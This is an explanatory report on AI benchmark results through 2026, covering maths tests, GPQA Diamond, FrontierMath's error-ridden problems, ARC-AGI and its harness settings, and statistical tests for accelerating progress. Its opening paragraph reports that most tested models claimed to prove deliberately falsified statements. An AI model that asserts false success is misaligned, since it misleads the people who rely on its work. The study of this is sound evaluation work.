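Later models score better but still make unjustified claims of success. The MathArena team altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the falsehood or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. So a model that can write nearly perfect olympiad proofs may still claim to prove most of the false statements it receives.

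### AIME and GPQA Diamond reach their ceilings

By early 2026 the AIME could no longer separate the best models. GPT-5 had scored 95% on the 2025 papers, and GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT of February 2026, or about one miss per 30 problems. The MathArena team had built a harder test of the same type from 12 contest problems that every model it tried in August 2025 failed. By May 2026 the best score on that set was 80%. Selecting problems this way exaggerates later progress a little, because some of the failures were bad luck. Newer models may also have trained on the solutions.

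GPQA Diamond took a few months longer. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports results for old and new models under the same conditions. The table also gives the average number of wrong answers out of the 198 questions. Some averages end in a half because Vals AI uses two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Wrong answers on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 50.3% | 98.5 |
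| o1 | December 2024 | 81.7% | 73.2% | 53 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89.2% | 84.1% | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95.0% | 85.6% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 91.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | 95.5% | 9 |

The scores agree well with other testers' results. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 88% here and 87% in tests by Epoch AI. The top score on Vals AI's list didn't change after February 2026. On September 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still first, less than half a question ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Developers' own figures were also close. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, all from between February and April 2026 and less than one question apart.

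Some of the remaining errors may lie in the test. The researchers behind *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had experts go through GPQA Diamond again and marked seven of its 198 questions as unreliable, because the experts disagreed with the people who wrote them. Epoch AI's estimate, which LabIndex reports, is that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, or about 16. Suppose that a model knows the answer to every valid question and can only guess at the others. If a share *v* of the questions is valid, its expected score is

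*v* + (1 − *v*)/4.

This gives a ceiling of 97% if seven questions are bad, and 94% if 8% of the questions are. Several models have already passed 94%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. If 16 questions were invalid, GPT-6 Astra would have matched the official answer on at least nine of them, compared with four expected from guessing. Either fewer questions are invalid than Epoch AI estimated, or models reproduce some wrong official answers, possibly because they saw them in training. Either way, a difference of a point or two between leading models is almost no evidence of a difference in their knowledge of science.

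Scores on GPQA Diamond kept rising for more than a year after o1 before they neared the ceiling. After correction for guessing, the gain from o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.1 in log-odds over 14 months, or about 1.8 a year. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was about 0.7 a year. Each rate comes from only two models, and the later one depends on a score so close to the ceiling that different answers to two or three questions would change the rate noticeably.

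### FrontierMath after o3

FrontierMath had the most room for improvement, since the released o3 scored only 10% in Epoch AI's tests. The table shows scores in those tests from o3 onward.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 10% | – | original |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – | original |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25%, or 29% with a larger token limit | – | original |
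| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | original |
| December 2025 | best score of the year | 41% | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | revised |

Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on Tier 4, solving six of the 48 problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. GPT-5 Pro also solved six in a second run, but not the same six. By then, models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once across all runs, and by March 2026 the total was 20. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one of these. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently located a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and that the problem's author had not known about the preprint. Finding an obscure paper is a research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

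Claude Fable 5 ranked first when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the revised version on June 12. Anthropic, its developer, is not known to have had the kind of access to the problems that caused the dispute over OpenAI's scores. Fable 5 also did no worse on Tier 4 than on the easier tiers. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that the tiers no longer reflected difficulty for the strongest models.

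### The June 2026 revision

Part of the rise on FrontierMath from 50% in March to 87% in June, which looks like the biggest jump in the test's history, comes from a change in the test. On May 11 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, it changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

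The errors held down high scores much more than low ones, and a simple formula shows by how much. If a share *e* of the problems was impossible to get right and a model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, its score on the old version was

(1 − *e*) × *s*.

With *e* at one third, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 means it solved 75% of the sound problems. If all the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed had been impossible, *e* would be 43% and GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 87% of the sound ones, the same as Fable 5's score. Both figures are upper limits, because some of the errors were probably small enough for a good solver to get the expected answer anyway. Still, the published scores on Tiers 1 to 3 alone are not enough to determine how much better Fable 5 was than GPT-5.4 Pro.

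The evidence is firmer on Tier 4, where Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems (88%). Only 12 problems had been corrected, so it solved at least 24 whose text had not changed. By March, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems, and all models across all runs had together solved 20. So at least some of the progress in those three months did not come from the corrections.

The errors also change the interpretation of the previous year's results. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI concluded that less than 70% of the test was within their reach. About 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 turned out to need no correction. The match is partly coincidence, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but errors in the test probably explain much of what looked like a limit of the models. The errors also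 made progress look slower than it was. From o4-mini's 19% to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, the gain in log-odds was 1.45 on the published scores, but it was 2.0 if a third of the problems were impossible.

Scores from the two versions therefore shouldn't be plotted on one trend line. Retesting older models on the new version makes the scores comparable, and Epoch AI did this for a selection of them. Scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts.

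### Forecasts and outcomes

FrontierMath scores rose faster than some informed forecasters expected in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews the forecasts he made as a member of a forecasting panel. GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025, when he estimated that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He therefore expected a gain of seven points in 16 months, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

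The 94% was measured after the revision. No model could have scored close to that on the faulty version, so the forecast's error looks larger than it was. But the forecast had already failed on the old version. Models passed 32% a year before Todd's date, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast halfway between the two, and the faster rate continued. He had also misread the scale. At a steady pace of improvement, a score that rises from 2% to 4% is likely to rise from 10% to 20% in about the same time, but he had expected something closer to 10% to 12%. In log-odds, these two doublings are gains of 0.7 and 0.8.

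Forecasters did better on FrontierMath for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey whose median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. They may have been right partly by luck. The survey's starting point was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's December announcement of o3. Anyone who started from 24% expected a gain of about 0.7 in log-odds over the year. Models gained 1.8 in log-odds in eight months, measured from the released o3's score of 10%.

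### Open problems

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in a separate Epoch AI collection of problems that mathematicians have failed to solve. In September, Todd writes, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. When Todd wrote in October, nobody had formally validated the result, and he thought validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054.

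## 2025 and 2026: later models on ARC-AGI and its harder versions

ARC Prize responded to rising scores by replacing its test in March 2025 and again in March 2026. The best models scored close to zero on each new version at first, then improved quickly. Both increases can be compared with o3's on the original puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI released o3. It kept the coloured grids, worked examples and hidden rules, but the rules were longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning. A typical rule in ARC-AGI-1 is that objects fall to the bottom of the grid.

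ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2*, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches its outline. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place them in order. The grids are also larger and hold more objects. The longer rules make brute-force search much harder.

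ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks means that each task met this standard. The average person solved about two thirds of the test grids they attempted. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle according to one ARC Prize paper and five minutes according to another, compared with about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

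The first scores on ARC-AGI-2 were very low. ARC Prize measured the released o3 at 2.9% on the semi-private tasks, at $2.52 per task, and o4-mini at 2.3%, at $0.23 per task. The same models at the same settings had scored 53% and 42% on ARC-AGI-1. With 120 tasks, 2.9% is three or four puzzles, and ARC Prize treats anything below 5% as noise. The brute-force program that won the 2020 competition scored 1.6%. o3's large lead on ARC-AGI-1 therefore disappeared on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it had become good at finding short rules but not at finding rules in general.

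### From 3% to 96%

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | – | 54% | $31 |
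| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 83.3% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

The 2025 figures after April come from ARC Prize (2025), the GPT-5.4 Pro score from IntuitionLabs, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*. NVARC was scored on the private tasks and the commercial models on the semi-private ones.

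Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13 times as high as o3 had eight months earlier, a gain of 3.0 in log-odds, and cost slightly less per task. More spending per answer therefore can't explain this part of the improvement. Its cost per task was also less than half of the $5 bonus that ARC Prize paid its human testers for each puzzle they solved.

Extra compute did explain the company Poetiq's gain. Its software runs a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% at 38 times the cost, or about 14 points for each tenfold increase in spending. The o3 preview had gained about five points per tenfold increase by making extra attempts. As with Greenblatt's programs, the loop can check solutions exactly against a puzzle's worked examples.

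By June 2026 ARC-AGI-1 was no longer useful for comparing the best models. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have scored 98.5% on it. Because their scores are identical, they probably failed the same one or two puzzles, which may be flawed or have more than one reasonable answer. Smaller models had also caught up with the scores that drew attention in December 2024. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters judging by its name, scored 87.5%, the same as the o3 preview's larger run, but only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

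### ARC puzzles in the training data

Some of this progress may have come from training on ARC-style puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the model's reasoning included the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, so the model had recognised the puzzles from their format.

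A model that recognises the format has not necessarily practised on the puzzles. The public puzzles and their colour key had been online for years, so it could have learned the key from ordinary web text. ARC Prize believes that this exposure helped models on both versions of the test, but said it couldn't tell whether developers had intended it or how much it had raised scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how practice could help even on hidden puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, these puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that a hidden one is likely to resemble one the model has already solved. ARC Prize made this easier by matching the public and hidden sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage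 point. It did this to make scores on the two sets comparable.

Even tiny networks can do well on ARC-AGI with specialised training. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another network, with 76 million parameters and no prior training, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition, close to Claude Opus 4.5's score in December. These networks do nothing else, so a good ARC score alone is poor evidence of general ability. The case that commercial models had made real progress rests more on their gains on other tests in the same period.

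### ARC-AGI-3

On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the grid changes only after the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic controls. ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for the first level.

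There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. This time ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones and harder, so that practice on the public games would help less. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the level score is

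*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model can't score more than the weighted share of the levels it has finished, however quickly it finished them.

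The human number *h* comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished a level and takes the upper median, for example the third-best of five. The 100% mark therefore represents a good player rather than an average one. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would have scored 6.7%. A model that did this in one game out of 13 and failed everything else would have scored about the same as Opus 4.6. Five weeks later, the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

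### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That was far above any earlier model, but OpenAI was puzzled that the score was so low, because the same model had beaten commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness.

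ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short replies it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the earlier history when the record grew too long, a method it calls compaction. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

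The same model scored 13.3% in one month and 38.3% in the next, under different settings. Someone who did not know about the settings would have concluded that OpenAI had released a much better model. The scoring formula also enlarged the gain, because the squared ratio turns a 1.7-fold saving in actions into a threefold rise in score. But part of the gain came from completing new levels. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level in official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six.

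OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set the official record of 30.2% the week before. But OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since its products run with both settings on and it had trained the model to work that way. ARC Prize has a good argument too. A plain harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize told models in the prompt that their replies would carry over to the next turn, so they could have written down any information they needed later. The Decoder quotes Chollet as saying that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he found acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

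ARC Prize had kept harnesses out of its official scores after an early experiment. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model search its own game history with Python code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses encode their designers' knowledge of particular games. The 97.1% score also showed that the model could read the grids well enough to play.

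By the end of July, several people had reported scores of 99% or more on the public games with their own harnesses, at total costs between $400 and $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen, and use it to plan. These results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because the harness designers could play the public games while they worked.

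### The two harnesses in the autumn of 2026

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize has since tested other models both ways.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
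| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which almost certainly comes from a provider adapter.

The choice of harness changes both the ranking and the apparent speed of progress. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points, while with the adapters all four models are too close to 100% to tell apart. ARC Prize's table of results has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, in which the record rises from Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July to GPT-6's 99.95% in September. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, so about 32 points of the 70-point rise came from the better model and the rest came from changing the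 harness.

Those 32 points are still a very large gain for six weeks. The best scores under the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. Even without the adapters, this was one of the fastest climbs on any of these tests.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of the game, much as the harness designers had made models do in July. More reasoning also made the tests cheaper, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. With the standard harness, the run at the maximum reasoning setting cost about $26,000, while the run at medium cost $48,000 and scored 24 points lower. Even so, the cheapest adapter run cost about $315 per game, roughly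 15 times what ARC Prize paid a tester.

### The competition of 2026

The annual ARC Prize competition is a useful check on commercial models, which run on large computers and whose training data may or may not resemble the hidden tasks. Entries run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

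That is a gain of 3.5 in log-odds in one year, on a budget too small for the kind of spending behind the o3 preview's scores. Some of the gain must come from specialisation. The 2025 winners had already trained a small model on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and competitors had another year to refine such methods on a format they knew well. The result is strong evidence that people can now build a cheap solver for this kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence that general reasoning has improved.

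Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. It had won a small preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a simple image-processing network that predicted which actions would change the screen. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, built around tasks that require new ideas.

### Comparing the climbs

Commercial models took about six years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, not counting the unreleased o3 preview. They took 12 to 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. With the standard harness, none had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026.

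Each version of ARC-AGI begins with scores near zero, partly because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. On such a test, even steady improvement looks like a slow start followed by a sharp rise, and the next version will repeat the pattern. ARC-AGI-3's scoring exaggerates this, because a model that halves its number of actions twice can go from 6% to 25% to 100%.

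The jump to o3 was the first of several gains of that size. According to OpenAI figures collected by IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 52.9%, a gain of 1.7 in log-odds. The gain from o1 to the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 was 1.1.

The rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores still differs from the later rises because only reasoning models and systems built for the puzzles achieved it. In March 2026 ARC Prize wrote that the newest conventional models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, by then more than six years old. On ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the later models that scored higher were reasoning models, like the earlier ones that had scored near zero, and no comparable change of method is known to separate the two groups.

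The versions also seem to measure different abilities. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.55%. ARC Prize may have tested the two models with different harnesses, but that probably doesn't explain the 28-fold gap, since the harness only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A model can evidently do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still score close to zero on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so it would be a mistake to join the scores on the three versions into one trend line.

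## 2025 and 2026: statistical tests for a break in the trend

The later gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were as steep as o3's, but no single test covers enough time to show whether AI progress as a whole sped up. Scores on the AIME reached their ceiling by early 2026, and FrontierMath did not exist before o1. Two research groups have measures that cover several years. Epoch AI maintains the ECI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete.

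### How to test for a break

Testing for a break requires a measure that covers the years before and after it is suspected to have happened. The researcher fits different curves to the early data, such as one straight line and a pair of separate lines, and checks which better predicts the results of later models. This is a harder test than fitting the data at hand, because a curve with more adjustable parts can always fit those data more closely.

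OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and it scored 147.1 on the ECI. A line through the best conventional models up to February, extended to that date, gives 136.4, almost 11 points too low. A line through o1-mini and o1, the first two reasoning models to lead the index, gives 150.2, about three points too high. One comparison like this proves little, and a line through two points is very unreliable, so researchers repeat the exercise from many starting dates and average the errors.

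### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April, applied this method to four measures:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added so that the data start in March 2022;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time;
- a new index that combines several mathematics tests;
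- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs that sort data into classes, with five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch AI used the natural logarithm of the time horizon in minutes. On that scale, a trend with a constant doubling time is a straight line, so an acceleration means the doubling time got shorter.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They choose these values together so that an S-shaped function of *α*(*C* − *D*) fits the known scores as closely as possible. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link the tests they did take.

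The mathematics index works in a similar way, but with single questions in place of whole tests. Epoch AI used questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the Mock AIME, along with results from MathArena. The two-parameter item response model puts the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly at

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))).

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The log-odds of a right answer are *a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ). On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with ability 0 succeeds half the time, one with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time, and one with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time. With *a* = 2, the model with ability 1 reaches 88%. Epoch AI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the models' right and wrong answers, then rescaled the abilities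 to make them comparable with ECI scores.

The study came out two months before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. The faulty questions probably distort this index less than they distorted the raw percentages, because the statistical model rates a question that no AI system can answer as extremely hard, and such a question has little effect on the ability estimates.

For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI first corrected the scores for guessing and for questions on which the best achievable score is below 100%.

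Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with *t* in years since the first data point.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | a constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | one line for conventional models, another for reasoning models | allows both a jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a single breakpoint | allows a change of rate at a date the data choose |
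| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | acceleration whose strength depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | a rate that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | growth without limit by a fixed date |

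Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's errors on later models. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time to the fitting data, until no later models remained to test. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on models released within six months of the cutoff, because a shorter period would hardly have been a forecast and a longer one would have left too few dates to test.

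Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can turn each small improvement into a new data point and make progress look faster when it isn't. In one version it interpolated between records day by day, and in another it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four versions. To see which curves fit nearly as well as the best one, Epoch AI dropped one data point at a time (or a tenth of the days, in the daily versions) and counted how often the ranking changed. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

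Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Across those three measures, the reasoning split fitted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a rate of progress two to three times that of conventional models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because developers' recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on conditions like WeirdML's. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break.

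Epoch AI already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered and could choose the dividing line accordingly, which gave the split an advantage over the other curves. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have done this. The result is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of model followed different paths than that anyone could have predicted the change.

### The size of the jump and the new rate

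Epoch AI updated the split with ECI data from September 1, 2026. It drew one line through the ten conventional models that were the best of their kind at release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another through 13 leading reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The slopes of these lines are the rates of six and 14 points a year. Comparing their heights also gives an estimate of the jump.

| Date | Conventional line | Reasoning line | Gap |
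|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| February 27, 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 |
| June 9, 2026 | 143.7, if extended | 162.0 | 18.2 |

The level shift on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The rest of the gap comes from the difference in slope, which accounted for about three quarters of the total gap by June 2026. That share depends on extending the conventional line 15 months past its last data point.

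Comparing a single pair of models gives a similar answer. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best conventional model of that June. At the old rate of six points a year, that is about a year of progress. The two models came out 12 weeks apart, which accounts for about a point and a half and leaves about five points, or ten months of progress, unexplained. The size of the lead is quite uncertain, since the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, or between three and eight points above Claude.

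GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, is the last model on the conventional line. It scored 137.6, one point above o1-mini, which was more than five months older. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic had released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. The full o1 was ten weeks older than GPT-4.5 and scored five points higher. GPT-4.5 was about two points above the trend line for conventional models, so those models were still improving, but from a lower level than reasoning models.

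Few later models can extend the comparison, because Epoch AI counts everything after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Its table includes some that, judging by their names, answer without long reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 in April 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 in May 2026. The GPT-5.5 Instant score is almost exactly on the old trend line for conventional models, extended to that date. The full GPT-5.5, from the same spring, scored 158.7.

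Pairs of models built on the same base isolate the effect of reasoning training better. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, a difference of 6.6 points. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of one 235-billion-parameter model, and the Thinking version scored 5.7 points higher. Both differences are close to o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supports a level shift equal to roughly a year of progress. The gap did not widen between the two pairs, as it would if the slope had changed lastingly. But two pairs are too few to settle whether the slope changed, and by then ordinary chat models had probably learned something from the output of reasoning models, which would narrow the gap.

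*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers similar evidence from models that had to answer without writing any reasoning. It used 43 sets of questions and compared the models' results with the time people typically need to answer. Without a chain of thought, leading models such as GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that leading models could answer half the time had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, much more slowly than METR's time horizons, for which models may reason and use tools. The tasks differ as well, so not all of the difference in pace comes from the chain of thought.

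### A break that came five months before o1

Before the April study, Epoch AI had looked for the break without specifying which models were reasoning models. It fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI records from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they met. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. The frontier score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

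Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, which penalise each extra parameter. Lower values are better. The broken line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The difference in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of the break. The BIC ratio is 5.7 to 1, so the evidence for a break is respectable but far from overwhelming.

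The estimated date of the break is a problem for the view that reasoning models caused it. The date is five months before o1-preview was released, and the 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

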